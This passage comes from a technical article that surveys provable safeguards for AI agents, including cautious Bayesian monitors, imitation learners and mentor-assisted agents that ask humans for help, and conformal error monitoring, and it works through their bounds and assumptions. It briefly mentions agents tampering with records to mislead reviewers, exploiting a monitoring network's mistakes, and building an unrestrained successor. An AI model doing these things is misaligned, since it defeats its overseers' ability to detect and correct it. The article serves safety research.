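Bengio and colleagues also consider a case much like that of the reviewers who trusted false notes. Under one hypothesis, the label reflects whether harm occurred, and under another, only whether someone recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no label can distinguish the two, so with high probability both stay in the group. If the first hypothesis treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records count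 as evidence against the true hypothesis. Asking the misled reviewers would have the same effect, so the question must go to someone who can check for the backup directly.

### Asking the person whom the system imitates

The same idea works for a system that acts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns to act like a human demonstrator and hands over control when its plausible models of that person disagree. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

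Suppose two models are plausible. Under the first, the demonstrator would delete a directory with probability 0.30 and keep it with probability 0.70. Under the second, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. The imitator deletes the directory with probability 0.01, keeps it with probability 0.70, and asks with probability 0.29.

If the demonstrator would never delete the directory, the true model assigns deletion zero probability. From the first round, the imitator does too, as long as the true model is in the group. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior probability of the true model, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take.

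Cohen and colleagues also limit the questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking in round t and the system has A actions to choose from, then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big]\le \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, although the total number of questions may grow as fast as $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, δ = 0.001 and a prior credence of one half for the true model, the constants make the right-hand side about 10¹². The left-hand side can't exceed a million in a million rounds even if the imitator always asks, so the bound doesn't limit the number of questions over that period.

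The simulation went far better. It used about 531,000 possible models of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three demanding clients. Over 32,768 rounds, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times, or in 1.5 per cent of rounds. Clients would quit if the evidence that somebody else was choosing reached 100 to 1, but none did in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator would rarely cause. Cohen and colleagues prove that such events stay unlikely under the imitator, but their bound falls only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator. With two actions, a million rounds, a prior credence of one in a million and δ = 0.001, the bound drops below 100 per cent only for events less likely than $e^{-3.6\times10^{15}}$.

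### What these guarantees assume

The most serious objection to both methods is that they assume the truth is one of the hypotheses. If it isn't, all the plausible hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer, and the system proceeds without asking. For example, a Bradley-Terry class can't represent cyclic preferences, so agreement among its members is no evidence about a cycle. Cohen and colleagues concede that no computational model of a person will match the person exactly. An operator therefore still needs to randomly audit cases the monitor doesn't ask about.

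The true model's prior credence may also be tiny. In the running example, a grid with 500 values for each of 100 weights gives each weight vector a prior of about 10⁻²⁷⁰. Even if the true weights lay exactly on the grid, the monitor would have to consider any hypothesis with a credence above 10⁻²⁷³, which would include almost every hypothesis for a very long time. Cohen and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator make every decision at first. This can quickly raise the true model's credence if most wrong models disagree with it early on.

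A cautious monitor is also hard to compute. Sampling from the posterior already takes too much computation for a provable 622-nat bound, and the monitor must find the most alarming hypothesis among those with very little credence, which is harder. A sample of 10,000 models would almost certainly miss one with a credence of one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to do the search, but they point out that an agent might then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

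### A mentor and a measure of distance

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that decides whether to ask by measuring how far the current situation is from those in which it has already seen a mentor act. This method does not use a posterior.

The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, so small risks compound. With a risk of one in a million per round, the average payoff stays at 0.999999, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds is about 37 per cent. Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as the number of rounds,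 T, grows. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions.

In general, an agent cannot avoid confident errors by asking a human. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of 0.000025. Knowing the right choice in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the human mentor runs no risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1, its maximum.

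The algorithm succeeds when the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in settings where catastrophes are impossible. The class must either have a finite limit on the mistakes an adversary can force, or have finite VC dimension and receive a smoothed stream of inputs. The algorithm also assumes local generalization, meaning that using the mentor's action from a similar situation raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

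In each round, the algorithm picks a policy from the class, favouring those that have matched the mentor so far. With a small probability, it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update these preferences. It also asks whenever the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a nearby situation. The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the distance check limits how much harm each departure can do.

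Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where n is the number of features that define the distance. With one feature and a million rounds, these expressions are 0.01 and 100,000. With 100 features, they are 0.93 and about 966,000, so the agent asks nearly every time and still has almost no guarantee. Bringing the first expression down to 0.01 would take 10⁴⁰² rounds.

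Local generalization is also a strong assumption for the server agent. Two directories may have almost identical features even though only one holds the sole backup. The assumption then holds only if L is huge or a feature records whether another copy exists.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be impossible to leave. In the paper's simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which.

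The extension compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned by following its own path from the same starting state, so the loss from destroying the backup counts against the agent even if it acts sensibly afterwards. The paper proves that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense, for all permitted problems, also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Average regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both approach zero, even with infinitely many states, but the rate gets much worse as the number of features grows.

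### An agent that expects the worst from anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) again uses Bayesian caution, but for an agent that maximises reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward, averaged with less weight on later rounds, falls to −1 or below.

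Suppose the agent has never deleted a directory. Some hypotheses in its prior match all its experience so far but predict a reward of −L forever after the first deletion. No experience before that deletion can count against them. If their total credence is 0.001 and L is 3,000, the expected reward after a deletion is at most 0.999 − 3, or about −2. The agent therefore leaves the first deletion to a mentor.

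Ebtekar and Cohen prove this for every event that a computer program can recognise. If K is the length in bits of the shortest such program and L is at least $2^{K+C}$ for some constant C, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The expected number of rounds in which the agent hands over for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w ,$$

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further round and w is the prior credence of the true environment. This limit doesn't grow with T. Mentors also take over at random, increasingly rarely, so that the agent can learn from them and eventually do about as well as the best one.

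Strengthening one guarantee weakens the other, because L grows exponentially with K. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, with C set to zero, L must be about a million. If γ = 0.9 and w is one in a million, the limit on safety handovers is then 145 million rounds. A realistic description of "deletes the only backup" would need far more than 20 bits.

The exact agent is also impossible to compute, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. Its protection against an event weakens once a mentor has caused that event. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

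### Limiting the share of errors instead

Adaptive conformal methods need neither a true hypothesis nor a mentor's policy class. A conformal monitor outputs the set of labels that it considers possible, and it can ask a human when the set contains both. An error is a round in which the label that occurs is outside the set. The monitor adjusts its caution with the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

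where α is the target error rate, λ is a step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ means larger sets. Each error makes the monitor much more cautious, and each round without one makes it slightly less so.

Adding up the updates gives the guarantee. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every label and no error is possible, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty and an error is certain. It therefore never strays further than λ outside the range from 0 to 1. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state the resulting bound, which holds for any sequence:

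$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

With a target of 0.001, the same starting value and λ = 0.01, the monitor makes between 899 and 1,101 errors in a million rounds. The count has a lower limit because, if the monitor makes too few errors, the rule makes it less cautious until more occur. From one million to ten million rounds, the number of errors rises to about 10,000, while the log-loss bound in the running example grows by only 115 nats, enough for 25 more confident errors if the labels follow a fixed rule.

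Huriot and colleagues use the method to decide when a robot should switch from its normal controller to a cautious one. A learned function estimates how safe each action is, and the method tracks how often this estimate turned out too optimistic. In two simulated driving tasks, the method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. They call the guarantee "soft" because it limits only the long-run share of errors. They also measure errors against the learned function's own later estimates, so an action that the function wrongly rates as safe both before and after it is taken doesn't count.
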